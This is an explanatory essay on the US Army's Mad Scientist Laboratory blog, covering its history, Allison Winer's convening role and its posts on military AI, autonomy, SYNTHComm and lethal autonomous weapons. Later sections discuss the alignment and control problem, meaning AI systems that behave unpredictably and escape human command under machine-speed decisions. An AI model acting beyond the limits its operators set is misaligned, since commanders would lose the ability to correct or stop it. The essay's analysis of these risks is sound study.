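# Allison Winer and the Mad Scientist Laboratory Blog on AI and Autonomy

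## The blog, Allison Winer's role and the "operational environment"

The Mad Scientist Laboratory is a blog about the future of war. A US Army intelligence staff runs it as part of the Mad Scientist Initiative, which gathers ideas from people outside the Army through conferences, contests, online events and a podcast. The blog has covered artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines from the start, alongside megacities, biology, disinformation and wargaming. Guest officers, academics, analysts and fiction writers contribute much of the writing. The editors introduce each piece with a short note, and the blog carries a disclaimer that guests' views do not necessarily reflect official ones.

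### From TRADOC to T2COM

The Mad Scientist initiative first ran from 2000 to 2010 and lapsed because of the Army's continual deployments to Afghanistan and Iraq, according to GovCIO Media's *Who Are the Army's Mad Scientists?* That profile is undated, but it describes the blog as two months old, which places it in early 2018. Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), the headquarters then responsible for the Army's training and doctrine, relaunched the initiative in 2015. The Association of the United States Army, in *The Mad Scientist Initiative* (2016), explained the reasoning that innovation depends on broad collaboration with non-traditional partners, and that the Army writes the conferences' findings into its own concepts and technology assessments.

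The blog followed on 9 November 2017, according to the editor's note to its 500th post, which also served as the show notes for *Precursor to Victory* (2024), an episode of the podcast The Convergence. An early self-description, copied on the public database LittleSis, calls the blog a "marketplace of ideas about the future of our society, work, and conflict". Lee Grubbs, the initiative's director, told GovCIO Media that contributors should feel free to disagree with the staff's thinking about the future. Grubbs, a retired military intelligence officer working as a civil servant, had a team of five at the time. *Army Mad Scientist Initiative advances goal to assess, analyze the operational environment* (Melling, 2024) still named Grubbs as director in December 2024. The initiative was part of TRADOC's intelligence staff, known as the G-2, under Ian Sullivan.

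The Army inactivated TRADOC, the blog's parent command, on 26 September 2025 (Borgeson, 2025, *Turning the page*) and activated Transformation and Training Command (T2COM) in Austin, Texas, on 2 October (Borgeson, 2025, *Transformation and Training Command activated*). Breaking Defense's *Army sunsets Futures Command, activates Transformation, Training Command* (2025) explains that T2COM combined TRADOC with Army Futures Command, a seven-year-old headquarters that the Army deactivated at the same time. The change was smaller for Mad Scientist than it sounds, since a 2019 Army News Service article had already described the initiative as nested within both commands.

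Neither of Borgeson's announcements mentions the blog, so the evidence for its move comes from the site itself. Its posts were at a TRADOC web address in 2024 and at a T2COM address by September 2026, with a menu link to the T2COM G-2. A banner with the new command's name is in a folder for September 2025, which suggests that the staff prepared the change as the merger happened. The exact date of the address change is unknown.

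### Allison Winer

Two press reports establish Winer's role. In early 2018 GovCIO Media named her as the initiative's deputy director and said she led its engagement, which meant finding outside experts, communities and events and connecting the Army to them. In her quoted remarks, which are about conference audiences, she said the team built each one "from the ground up" and included people who work in the field under discussion. The team invited about 125 people to a typical conference, and about 500 more watched online.

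The second report, *Mad Scientist Initiative Helps Illustrate 'Realm of the Possible'* (Suits, 2019), dated 20 May 2019, gives Winer's title as "deputy director of engagement". Winer told Suits that the initiative exists to address the Army's opportunities and challenges in the near, middle and far term. She described the blog and social media as crowdsourcing tools, useful for polling an audience or starting a conversation. She also defended science fiction as "a kind of forecasting" that lets the Army use storytelling and historical analysis to write about what might be possible.

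Winer gives no view on AI or autonomy in either report, and no post or talk under her name on either subject has been found. The closest is a line in Suits's article about a conference in Austin, which lists among the findings a need to set "left and right boundaries for artificial intelligence and autonomy". That line is the reporter's summary of the conference's findings and should not be attributed to Winer.

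It is also unclear whether she still holds the post. The 2019 article is the latest report that names her in that role. Melling's December 2024 article quotes Grubbs and Sullivan and does not mention her, though an article about one wargaming conference would not necessarily list the whole staff. The posts of September and October 2026 appeared under Kunal Chauhan's name. Winer's documented influence on the blog is therefore as a convener in its first years, when she helped decide which outsiders the Army heard from.

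### How a post comes together

Posts follow a fixed format. Each opens with a number and a title, followed by a note in square brackets in which the editor introduces the guest, summarises the argument and explains why the Army should care. The note ends with "Read on!" and the guest's text follows. Many posts close with a list of earlier posts on related topics; the list under post 500 has fifteen.

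Two posts from September 2026 show how the notes work. In *Sabotage as a Service*, Chauhan (2026) posted an essay by Dorsel "Flip" Boyer, an analyst on the T2COM intelligence staff, about Russia's recruitment of one-time saboteurs through messaging applications. The editors credit the argument to Boyer and then connect it to "NATO's future operating environment". A week earlier, in *Non-Kinetic Warfare and a Way Ahead*, Chauhan (2026) had posted a piece by Stefan Banach, a retired colonel whose proposals include an international convention on non-kinetic war, meaning attacks on minds, data and identities without physical force. The editors call the analysis "incisive" and its implications "existential" in their own voice, then report what Banach "contends". The notes therefore both summarize and promote the posts. They are good evidence of what the editors think their readers should worry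 about, but weaker evidence that the Army accepts a guest's claims. A "guest" can also be a member of the staff that runs the blog, as Boyer is.

Contributors write by invitation or in response to a public request. Grubbs told GovCIO Media that the team's monthly "calls for ideas" were a way to keep conversations going between conferences. As an example, Grubbs said the Army had asked the team how Army bases would support a conflict in 2030 to 2050. The team used smart cities as an analogy, held a conference on them in 2017, put out a call for ideas and planned a second conference for June 2018 to produce a framework for investment. One early exercise of this kind concerned AI on the battlefield.

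Writing contests bring in a wider group of contributors. The 2019 science fiction contest, about a fight with a near-peer competitor in 2030, drew 77 submissions from inside and outside the Defense Department, according to Small Wars Journal, which published some of the semi-finalists. Melling reported that the team planned a 2025 contest on how current conflicts shape the way the Army may have to fight in 2034, with the entries to be used in a conference that autumn. Anyone may enter, but the Army sets the question, so a writer who answers it has already accepted that the war is coming and that the Army must get ready for it.

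### AI as a condition of war

The "operational environment" is the Army's term for the conditions, circumstances and influences that affect how a force is used and what its commander decides. In the Army's current model, it has five domains (land, air, sea, space and cyberspace) and three dimensions (physical, information and human). According to its masthead, the blog explores this environment, and the note to post 500 calls it the foundation of how the Army organises, trains and equips itself.

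The fullest statement of the idea is TRADOC's *Operational Environment 2024-2034*, published on 1 August 2024; post 499 has the same title. Melling and Pettigrew (2024), in *New operational environment study focuses on large-scale combat operations*, describe it as a complete update of TRADOC Pamphlet 525-92, from 2019, and TRADOC's *How Russia Fights in Large-Scale Combat Operations* gives the new edition the same number. The pamphlet sets out twelve conditions that TRADOC expects the Army to meet in a major war over the following decade, then five implications, which are ways the Army may have to change in response.

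Technology falls on the first side of that divide. According to the pamphlet, the Army "can expect to encounter" uncrewed systems across the battlefield. For defense, soldiers of every kind should know counter-drone equipment as well as their own weapons. The pamphlet mentions artificial intelligence only as something adversaries use. Weaker opponents will use open-source AI, commercial technology and public data to approach parity with the United States. China wants to move to "intelligentized" warfare, its term for building AI into its forces and its way of fighting, so that it can process information faster, speed up decisions, direct swarms and influence minds.

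American military thinkers have long been concerned with the speed of decisions, which writers on the blog usually discuss in terms of the OODA loop. The strategist John Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself (makes sense of what it has observed), decides and acts. Each action changes the situation, so a side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to circumstances that no longer hold. On this account, AI is dangerous in a rival's hands because it could shorten every step.

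The pamphlet emphasises people in its response to the Chinese programme. TRADOC argues that Chinese leaders worry about corruption in the lower ranks and would like, as far as possible, to replace individual soldiers' decisions with guidance from machines. The US Army, by contrast, treats its soldiers' intuition and improvisation as its greatest advantage. This view underlies mission command, in which commanders state their intent and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. Mission command depends on competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation, and it requires subordinates to show disciplined initiative and accept risk. The contrast may be too simple, because TRADOC offers no evidence for its claim about Chinese motives and notes elsewhere in the pamphlet that China is training more adaptable officers and funding research on teams of humans and machines.

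The frame leaves some room for the question of what the Army should build. The pamphlet includes a forecast that uncrewed ground vehicles will enter tunnels and buildings first, keeping soldiers out of harm's way. In an official description, the U.S. Army (2018) went further. It credited the initiative's 2017 conferences with helping to develop its own robotics and autonomy strategy, and listed among their themes that humans working with AI would best support future commanders. It also predicted that the "fight after next" would set AI against AI. The emphasis on rivals in 2024 is probably due in part to the pamphlet being written by an intelligence staff, whose job is to describe threats while others decide what to buy.

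Post 500 fits the narrower reading. Its editor's note says the new assessment focuses on how adversaries learn from recent wars and adapt, and recommends the assessment as a guide to integrating "the threat" into training, doctrine and modernisation. The post lists fifteen related posts, of which two mention drones in the title and none mentions AI.

The pamphlet assumes that revolutionary technological changes affecting large-scale combat were unlikely before 2034. Guests on the blog did not keep to this assumption. *The Evolution of the Loop* (Chauhan, 2026), posted in October 2026, starts from the premise that AI already challenges the idea of command as a human activity.

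### What the titles name

The blog covers a wider range of subjects than the pamphlet, and its titles give a rough measure of the difference. An archived list of its web addresses contains 509 numbered posts, from 5 to 515 in late 2024. The count below includes every title containing "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "autonomy", "robot", "drone", "swarm" or a variant of these, and treats "unmanned", "UAV" and "UAS" as words for drones. It counts reposts separately and assigns each title to one theme based only on its wording.

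Fifty-one titles, or one in ten, qualify under that rule. Of these, 29 mention AI or machine learning, 8 mention autonomy or robots, and 14 mention drones or swarms.

| Theme | Titles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI into the US military's own work | 10 | "Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Military Operations" (198); "The AI Study Buddy at the Army War College" (455 and 459) |
| Foreign forces' drones and robots | 9 | "Russian Ground Battlefield Robots" (63); "The PLA and UAVs" (352) |
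| Propaganda and psychological operations | 4 | "Influence at Machine Speed" (55) |
| Law, ethics, bias and trust | 4 | "The Policy and Law of Lethal Autonomy" (305); "Thoughts on AI and Ethics from the Chaplain Corps" (479) |
| Trends, weapons and war in general, including fiction | 24 | "Trends in Autonomy" (6); "How Big of a Deal are Drone Swarms?" (261) |

The first two rows correct the impression the pamphlet leaves, by showing that about as many blog titles concern American use of AI as foreign use of machines. But the ten titles on American use are about integrating, applying and training, which assumes that adoption is settled. Only the four on law, ethics, bias and trust suggest a concern with whether a system should exist or deserves confidence. To that extent, the titles support the view that contributors ask how to adapt more often than whether to build.

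The blog's focus also shifted over time. Between posts 290 and 442, only one title mentions AI, while drones and robots appear eight times, several of them soon after the 2020 war in which Azerbaijan used drones to defeat Armenia. Nine of the sixty titles after "Hey ChatGPT, Help Me Win This Contract" (443) mention AI.

Titles understate the coverage of AI. The rule misses that ChatGPT post, a later interview with the chatbot, "Man-Machine Rules" (106), "Algorithms of Armageddon" (338) and two posts on Chinese "intelligentization". It would also miss a post on logistics or cities even if half of it were about AI.

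The count is generous in one respect, because not all drones are autonomous. Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine began as remotely piloted weapons, with a person watching the video, picking the target and steering. A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A system with a human in the loop falls between the two, because the machine may find and propose a target but a person must approve the attack.

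## The case for AI in command decisions

On 10 October 2018 the staff of the Mad Scientist Initiative asked the public how AI might change the battlefield. Their summary gives only the day and month, but the year must be 2018. The staff gathered answers through the blog, which started in November 2017, and published the takeaways as post 95, fifty posts before James's *Future OE Mission Command and Future OE Decision Cycles* (2019) appeared on 16 May 2019.

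About 115 people from military units, government agencies, technology companies, universities and elsewhere took part. The staff sorted the submissions into takeaways for the whole battlefield and ideas for three upcoming Army wargames on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; logistics; and command and control. Participants volunteered and the staff chose what to highlight, so the exercise gave wargame designers ideas but did not measure what experts believed.

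The staff agreed that lethal autonomous weapons deserved attention, but they thought AI's other uses would have wider effects. AI would allow war at machine speed and upset "human-centered battlefield rhythms", meaning a headquarters' routine of briefings, meetings and orders. On this view, the Army should worry more about whether a human headquarters staff can keep up than about whether a machine should be allowed to fire a weapon.

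Some contributors gave AI a supporting role. Brady Moore and Chris Sauceda's title for post 122, "The Guy Behind the Guy: AI as the Indispensable Marshal", casts AI as a senior aide to a commander. The Convergence's *Calling All Wargamers and Mad Sci Update* lists the post among the pieces associated with the exercise. Billy Barry and Lieutenant Colonel Blair Wilcox went further in Army Mad Scientist's *Hybrid Intelligence*, a podcast episode on the subject of post 512. They had paired with an AI to pass a course at the Army War College, and they argued that such partnerships can amplify a soldier's thinking. Passing a course is weak evidence for that, since coursework involves no enemy and little time pressure. James Mancillas's "Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Military Operations" (198) is on the reading list for The Convergence's *Do Androids Dream of Electric War*, an episode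 about autonomous weapons.

### The argument from speed

An AI aide that improves a commander's thinking is useful whether or not war speeds up. Lieutenant General Michael Groen went further and argued that commanders who refuse such help will lose. At an online forum reported by Breaking Defense (2020), he compared them to the armies of 1914, which sent cavalry with lances against machine guns because they did not understand the new technology. He feared that an army using traditional command and planning against an opponent with AI would repeat the mistake.

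Suppose an army takes ten minutes to fire at an artillery battery after detecting it, and enemy batteries move every five minutes. The army's shells will land on empty ground, however good its officers are. If the enemy uses AI to cut its own delay to two minutes, the army cannot choose to keep fighting at the old pace. Training would help only a little, because much of the delay comes from people reading reports, conferring and passing on orders. The army has to hand some of those steps to machines or lose the exchange. The enemy faces the same choice, so each side's automation puts more pressure on the other to automate.

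James Giordano and Elise Annett of the National Defense University develop this case in *The Evolution of the Loop*, which Chauhan posted as number 595 on 8 October 2026. Earlier technologies, they argue, mainly gave commanders more information, whereas AI contributes to the thinking itself. They find a part for it in every step of the OODA loop:

- **Observe:** Sensors keep a continuous watch.
- **Orient:** Software combines data from many sources and finds patterns that human analysts would not easily see.
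- **Decide:** Predictive models inform the choice between options.
- **Act:** Semi-autonomous and fully autonomous machines carry out the choice and adapt as conditions change.

The steps then merge into a continuous cycle that runs across a network of people and machines. The time between sensing and acting shrinks until a person can hardly intervene meaningfully, an effect Giordano and Annett call "cognitive compression". In heavily contested areas, they write, decisions must often be made within seconds or fractions of a second. Commanders would deal less with single decisions and more with systems that run many connected decision cycles almost at once.

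Giordano and Annett draw their evidence from the war in Ukraine. They link to a *New York Times* report of August 2026 and describe systems that can navigate, identify targets, adapt and kill with less and less continuous human oversight. This supports the claim that machines can now complete the whole cycle. It is weaker support for the claim that speed decides battles, since they write only that rivals with AI "may generate" a tempo that purely human-directed forces cannot match.

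They also ask readers to think of drones as nodes in a network rather than as separate aircraft or vehicles. They expect the next generation to communicate, cooperate and adapt together, and to make decisions jointly. This would make a force harder to break, because the network could survive the loss of any one node. It would also complicate any later inquiry, because investigators could not explain an attack from one drone's record if a dozen drones had pooled what they saw and settled on the target together.

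### SYNTHComm

Giordano and Annett's remedy is Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. The blog's editors introduce it as a way to reconcile mission command with decisions at machine speed while keeping the commander's intent and moral accountability "firmly in human hands". Giordano and Annett had been working on the idea for at least a year, and their earlier papers explain its parts.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, begin by distinguishing autonomous functions from autonomous systems. A machine may perform one task without human help and still depend on people for the rest. For example, a drone that finds its own way home after losing its radio link has an autonomous navigation function, but the drone as a whole is not autonomous if a person must approve every shot. Annett and Giordano therefore want anyone who calls a system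 autonomous to specify which of its functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how operators will enforce those limits.

The distinction lets them give software more freedom to gather intelligence or classify sensor data, while requiring immediate human evaluation and approval for choosing and attacking targets. Three kinds of safeguard support this division. Performance standards would cover accuracy, speed and recovery from faults, and would require decision paths that people can inspect. Correction mechanisms would detect errors, warn people early enough to act, and let them cut a mission off. For oversight, designers would write the system's basic logic, commanders would set the mission and its ethical limits, and supervisors in the field could override or halt the system. An archive would record the machine's actions and its operators' instructions.

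In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) added a scale of five levels of autonomy and described how human judgment weakens at each.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decide directly | Too much confidence in the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts outcomes | Decide, with structured reliance on AI | Options narrow early |
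| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set bounds | Watch and intervene | Monitoring becomes passive |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within defined missions | Design and authorise beforehand | Responsibility spreads across many people |
| 5. High | Directs itself across complex environments | Oversee strategy, away from the moment of action | Nobody can clearly attribute an action; conflict may escalate |

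Under SYNTHComm, a commander could move a system along this scale to suit the mission. High-risk situations would call for more human involvement, while urgent ones could use more autonomy with safeguards. The essay proposes checkpoints at which a person must approve any step past a defined escalation threshold, along with transparent outputs and auditable logs.

### What rivals have built

The argument from speed depends on having a fast opponent, and the blog covers two main candidates. Its posts on China include "Intelligentization and a Chinese Vision of Future War" (199), "The PLA and UAVs" (352), about automation and training with drones in the People's Liberation Army, and "Intelligentization and the PLA's Strategic Support Force" (463). The National Interest's *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare* describes an article, carried by several Chinese government journals, whose authors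 expect human fighters to gradually disappear from the front line.

*How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, found that the Chinese military had yet to adopt a definition of intelligentization, let alone a formal plan. Chinese theorists saw AI as a chance to leap past their rivals, and one predicted that Star Wars would "become a reality", but their writings did not carry official authority. The Chinese half of the premise therefore rests largely on stated ambition, which is weak evidence of what an army can do. An American planner may still have to take the ambition seriously, because it would be too late to respond once the capability had been proven in combat.

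The Russian evidence is more concrete and less flattering to the machines. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, wrote post 63, *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018), about the Uran-9, a robot the size of a small tank with a 30mm cannon. Russia had tested it in Syria. At a Russian defense conference in April 2018, the military researcher Andrei Anisimov gave a frank account of the results:

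- Operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 metres among low buildings, although its designers had intended up to three kilometres.
- They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half.
- The cannon fired late or failed to fire, and it worked only when the vehicle was standing still.
- The sensors could find and identify targets no more than two kilometres away.

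Anisimov concluded that uncrewed systems would not be effective in combat for another 10 to 15 years, until 2028 at the earliest. In the meantime, the Russians proposed sending such robots against fortified positions alongside other units, preferably for a single use. Bendett thought so many simultaneous failures pointed to wider problems, and noted that designers had still not achieved full autonomy. The blog returned to the subject in "Autonomous Robotic Systems in the Russian Ground Forces" (120) and "Major Trends in Russian Military Unmanned Systems Development for the Next Decade" (204).

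Russia still went ahead and had created a combat unit of Uran-9s by 2021. That year, Bendett told Breaking Defense (2021) that Russian developers faced the same technical hurdles as American ones and shared their concerns about human control. *To Robot or Not to Robot?* (Bendett, 2022) reported that Russian uncrewed systems performed weakly or were missing in the first two months of the invasion of Ukraine. Aerial drones later became central to how Russia found targets and directed artillery. Most ground robots remained in development, though a few cleared mines and gathered intelligence. Bendett traced some early drone losses to scripted exercises, in which the drones always found the enemy and the enemy rarely fought back.

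Ground robots have since become common, especially on the Ukrainian side. According to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Ukraine went within two years from one-off experiments to thousands of vehicles that carry supplies, do engineering work and support infantry. A study summarised in Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet* found that uncrewed vehicles deliver about 90 percent of Ukrainian supplies to the Pokrovsk section of the front. Russian ground robots handle only about 0.2 percent of Russia's logistics. Most have no armour, their batteries are limited, and small attack drones hit them easily. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes a further step, but also stresses that wheels and tracks cannot cross much of the ground that a soldier can climb or wade through. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots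 are increasingly going offensive* finds that Ukraine still needs infantry to clear trenches and hold ground.

Anisimov's timetable was too pessimistic, since robots were fighting in Ukraine well within ten years. His suggestion about how to use them was sounder, because some Ukrainian vehicles now carry explosives into Russian positions and do not return. Neither result gives much support to the argument from speed. Robots that carry ammunition or blow up a bunker are valuable because they keep people out of the line of fire, and an operator can steer them by satellite link at a human pace. The autonomous systems that Giordano and Annett cite are better evidence for cognitive compression than the remotely controlled machines, which are far more numerous.

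The Pentagon is moving ahead with AI while the question is still unsettled. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports a senior official's view that the Pentagon had used too little AI, and describes plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks. The Army is also rebuilding its command systems through a programme called Next Generation Command and Control. *The Army's Command-and-Control Reboot* (McFarlane, Ellis and Evans, 2026) presents the programme as a revolution in how the Army makes decisions and coordinates forces. Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane helped design the programme, so the assessment is not independent.

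### What stays with the commander

The proposed remedy for cognitive compression is meant to keep intent and accountability with the commander. But if a person cannot intervene in time, keeping them with the commander has to mean something other than intervention.

The problem is smaller than it looks if few decisions have to be made that fast. A crew defending a ship against a missile has seconds, while a staff planning to move a division has hours or days. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, points out that Boyd's model began with duels between fighter pilots and may not scale up to a campaign, where many people work through loops of different lengths. Acting at the moment of greatest advantage can also matter more than acting first, and bad intelligence does more harm when decisions are rushed. Johnson (2022) adds that the orienting step draws on human perception, emotion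 and rules of thumb. An army that automated every step because some are urgent would lose human judgment even in decisions that allowed time for it.

Commanders have to set controls on decisions that fast in advance. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, argues that AI turns Boyd's loop into a straight line from prediction to action, in which a machine acts once its confidence passes a set threshold. White wants commanders to set strict thresholds, test the algorithms under stress and install automatic circuit-breakers before the fighting starts. If a commander lets a defensive system fire whenever it is at least 95 percent sure that an object is hostile, and its estimates are accurate, as many as one shot in twenty could hit something harmless. The commander has accepted that rate without knowing what the objects will be. The estimates may also become inaccurate once an enemy learns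 to deceive the system. White also warns that opposing algorithms could drive each other into a crisis that neither side wanted.

Defenders of early control can reply that mission command already works this way, since a commander answers for what subordinates do out of sight. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, argues that commander's intent becomes decisive if artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most mental tasks) pushes war beyond the speed of human thought. But the comparison holds only if the subordinate understands what the commander meant and can recognise when the plan no longer serves it. Annett and Giordano said in 2025 that AI systems could not yet interpret intent accurately or weigh the moral consequences of an action. A machine also cannot, in any meaningful sense, refuse an unlawful order or stand trial for obeying one, as a human subordinate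 can.

SYNTHComm has moved towards early control. In 2025 Annett and Giordano accepted that waiting for a person would cause some delay, but argued that the delay was justified because it allowed better discernment. By May 2026 their emphasis had changed. In the abstract of *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), they propose to build the commander's intent and limits into the system and apply them continuously, "rather than relying on episodic human intervention". This suits a fast battle better, but it runs into a danger they had described a month earlier in the first part of *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). They warned that when human authority moves upstream into design and authorisation, it spreads across designers, commanders and operators until it is hard to say who is responsible for an outcome.

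Logs and assigned roles reduce that danger. They can show who set a limit, who approved a mission and whether the machine stayed within its bounds, which is enough to hold a commander responsible for a careless threshold. But they don't let the commander stop an attack that meets every rule and is still a mistake. The checkpoints are meant to do that, but if the machine waits for an answer, the force loses the speed that justified using it, and if a person has two seconds to approve, the approval is close to a formality. SYNTHComm is therefore reasonable for slow decisions, and for fast ones with narrow limits, such as shooting down incoming missiles. It does not resolve the case that cognitive compression makes most pressing, where a machine must choose quickly among people and places its designers did not foresee.

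Neither the 2025 paper nor the two parts of *Losing the Loop* report a trial of the framework. A useful trial would measure how often officers at a checkpoint catch a bad recommendation, how that changes when they have less time, and how much the delay harms their results in the exercise. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, similarly argues for judging the human-machine team by how well it adapts under uncertainty, rather than the model by its reliability alone. The trial would also need to test the officers' own skill. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and that deferring to machines weakens it. If they are right, officers who spend years approving a machine's recommendations will become worse at setting the limits on which SYNTHComm depends.

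## The case for human judgment and caution

SYNTHComm depends on machines that stay within the limits a commander sets. Mark Bailey, who chairs the department of cyber intelligence and data science at the National Intelligence University, doubts that anyone can guarantee this with modern AI. He made his case on The Convergence in August 2025. Bailey, an engineer by training, worked on biological defense as an Army officer, later worked as a data scientist for several intelligence agencies, and remains in the Army Reserve. He wants the military to use AI, but to start where a mistake would do little harm.

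### From opaque models to loss of control

Bailey begins with the simplest kind of statistical model, a straight line through data points, described by its slope and intercept. If the data show how much fuel a truck burns over different distances, the slope is the fuel it uses per kilometre and the intercept is what it burns before it moves. An engineer can check both against a real truck. A neural network is also a function fitted to data, but it may have billions of parameters, and nobody can say what each one means. Its predictions may be good, but it is called a black box because its users do not know how it reached them.

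The military buys equipment on the assumption that it will perform the same way under the same conditions. Bailey argues that nobody can promise this for a black box, which may behave in ways its designers could not have predicted from its inputs or simpler parts. This leads him to the alignment problem of making sure that an AI system does what people expect and acts in line with their values. Engineers will struggle to align a system if they cannot explain its behavior. A poorly aligned system then raises the control problem of how people keep command of a machine that may not do what they intended.

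Software trained to recognise enemy trucks from photographs in which most of the trucks are parked under camouflage nets may learn to recognise the nets instead. Nobody can see this in its parameters, and it will score well on any test that uses similar photographs. In combat it might mark a field hospital under a net as a target, and the only remaining safeguard would be an operator who notices the mistake in time.

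Bailey's argument is weakest where it moves from opacity to unpredictability. A commander cannot inspect a lieutenant's brain either, and enough testing can show how often a black box fails without showing why. But test results hold only under similar conditions, and an enemy will try to create different ones. Loss of control is a matter of degree, as Bailey recognises when he says that control becomes "a lot more difficult". His argument is therefore strongest against the fast systems that the argument from speed favours, because they leave an operator almost no time to overrule a mistake.

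### Machines that decide who dies

Bailey uses his coffee maker to explain the difference between automated and autonomous machines. If he programs it to brew at six in the morning, it will, unless the power fails. It will not decide to wait until seven or make decaf instead. An autonomous system makes its own decisions, so people can expect only a range of possible behaviors from it.

A commander might point a gun at a marked area, known as a kill box, and order it to fire at anything inside. Bailey regards this gun as automated because it responds to whatever is present, and the moral decision belongs to the commander. A drone that searched a town and decided who was a fighter would be autonomous, because it would choose its own targets.

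We can tell from this who made the decision, but not which weapon is safer. The gun will fire at a child in the kill box as reliably as at a soldier, whereas a less predictable weapon might recognise the child and hold fire. Predictability is a moral advantage only when the commander has good reason to know who could enter the area, which is more likely in empty desert than in a city.

Bailey thinks that a machine should not decide whether a person lives, for two reasons. The first comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that human beings have value in themselves. A machine cannot appreciate that value, so letting it choose whom to kill fails to respect human dignity. The second is that killing takes a psychological toll on the person who does it, which Bailey believes can restrain some of the brutality of war. He adds that he is not a combat veteran and is drawing on what he knows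 of people who are.

Evidence could count against the psychological reason. Fear, exhaustion and the desire for revenge also drive soldiers to commit atrocities, and a machine has none of them. The argument from dignity does not depend on how well the weapon performs. Under that argument, even a weapon that never hit a civilian would wrong the enemy soldiers it killed. Someone who judges a killing only by who died and whether it was necessary will not see this as a wrong, and Bailey does not offer that person a further argument.

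### What law and policy allow

Two officials who work on these rules gave a more permissive account in February 2021. Michael Meier advises the Army's top lawyer on the law of war and reviews the Army's proposed weapons. Shawn Steene worked on autonomous weapons policy in the Pentagon. No law or policy specifically prohibits autonomous weapons, according to *The Policy and Law of Lethal Autonomy* (2021), the staff's summary of their interview on The Convergence. Such weapons must still be able to tell lawful targets from non-combatants and keep attacks proportionate, and their users must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

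Meier and Steene's test differs from Bailey's. Bailey sees no special moral problem with the gun in the kill box, but under the rules Meier and Steene described, its inability to tell a soldier from a child is a serious defect. An autonomous weapon that could reliably make that distinction might satisfy the law and still be wrong to Bailey, because he thinks no level of performance answers the moral question. Meier and Steene thought that autonomous weapons would at first have to perform far better than a human, and that the standard might be reconsidered as trust grew.

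They also differ on responsibility and trust. Meier and Steene held that operators and supervisors will answer for what a weapon does, but it is harder to blame a supervisor for behavior that even the designers could not foresee. Both officials expected semi-autonomous weapons to build confidence in fully autonomous ones. They also thought younger people might trust the weapons more readily, though that trust would not make the weapons more reliable. Bailey also wants soldiers to start with modest uses, but partly so that they learn what AI gets wrong.

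The editors list Nathan White's "Thoughts on AI and Ethics from the Chaplain Corps" (479) as related reading for the Bailey interview. Reed (2024), an Army chaplain, explains that the corps has an interest in the subject because it has been responsible for the Army's ethics training in one form or another for almost 250 years. Reed wants that training to include AI. Better training could help an officer refuse a bad recommendation or set a more careful limit, but it would not meet Bailey's objection to autonomous killing, because the officer would no longer be making the choice.

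The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a human in the loop. A commander who authorises a weapon to attack a certain kind of target, in a set area and for a set time, may have exercised appropriate judgment even though nobody approved each shot. According to a congressional primer quoted in The Convergence, US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, and the United States was not known to have any.

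The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, so Meier and Steene were discussing the older version. The revision kept the central sentence almost word for word. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has changed the text since the editors quoted it in August 2025. Meier and Steene explained that the definition of "appropriate" may develop with the technology, so the meaning could change even if the wording does not.

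The editors present Bailey's ethical concerns alongside the progress of America's rivals. They describe a tension between the spread of AI weapons and national values that require transparency and oversight. They also describe an "asymmetry in ethics", in which adversaries race ahead, citing Chinese hopes of leapfrogging the United States and Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world. This framing makes moral restraint look like a handicap. Bailey was more even-handed, saying that Americans and people in other countries may each miss risks that the other sees.

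The editors' framing is also hard to reconcile with the policy they cite. Meier and Steene said that the Pentagon deliberately wrote its directives on autonomy without reference to the threat, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The primer reports that some senior leaders think the United States may be compelled to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Those leaders would let a rival's choices decide the matter, which the directives were meant to prevent. The editors quote both documents without mentioning this conflict. They also count armed drones used by a Mexican cartel as part of the spread of autonomous technology, although the drones may be remotely piloted.

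### Low-risk uses first

Bailey would decide where to use AI by asking what happens when it is wrong. Helping analysts sort large amounts of data passes this test if a person checks the results. The user also has to know enough about the subject to spot a false answer. Bailey compares AI to a calculator, which is of little use to someone who knows no arithmetic.

Low-risk uses can be hard to separate from high-risk ones, because people pass results on. Another office could choose targets from a list made by software that seems harmless because it only sorts intercepted messages. An army that followed Bailey's advice would have to review a tool each time someone found a new use for it.

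His proposal for acquisition addresses part of this problem. The Pentagon rates new technology on a scale of readiness levels, from basic research to proven use in operations, and normally expects a project to move up it. One of Bailey's students designed a version for AI that accounts for explainability and alignment and lets a system move back down when its context changes. For example, a target-recognition program proven in the desert might return to an earlier level before an army used it in a forest. This would slow deployment, but it would stop a good result in one setting from being taken as proof that a system works in every other.

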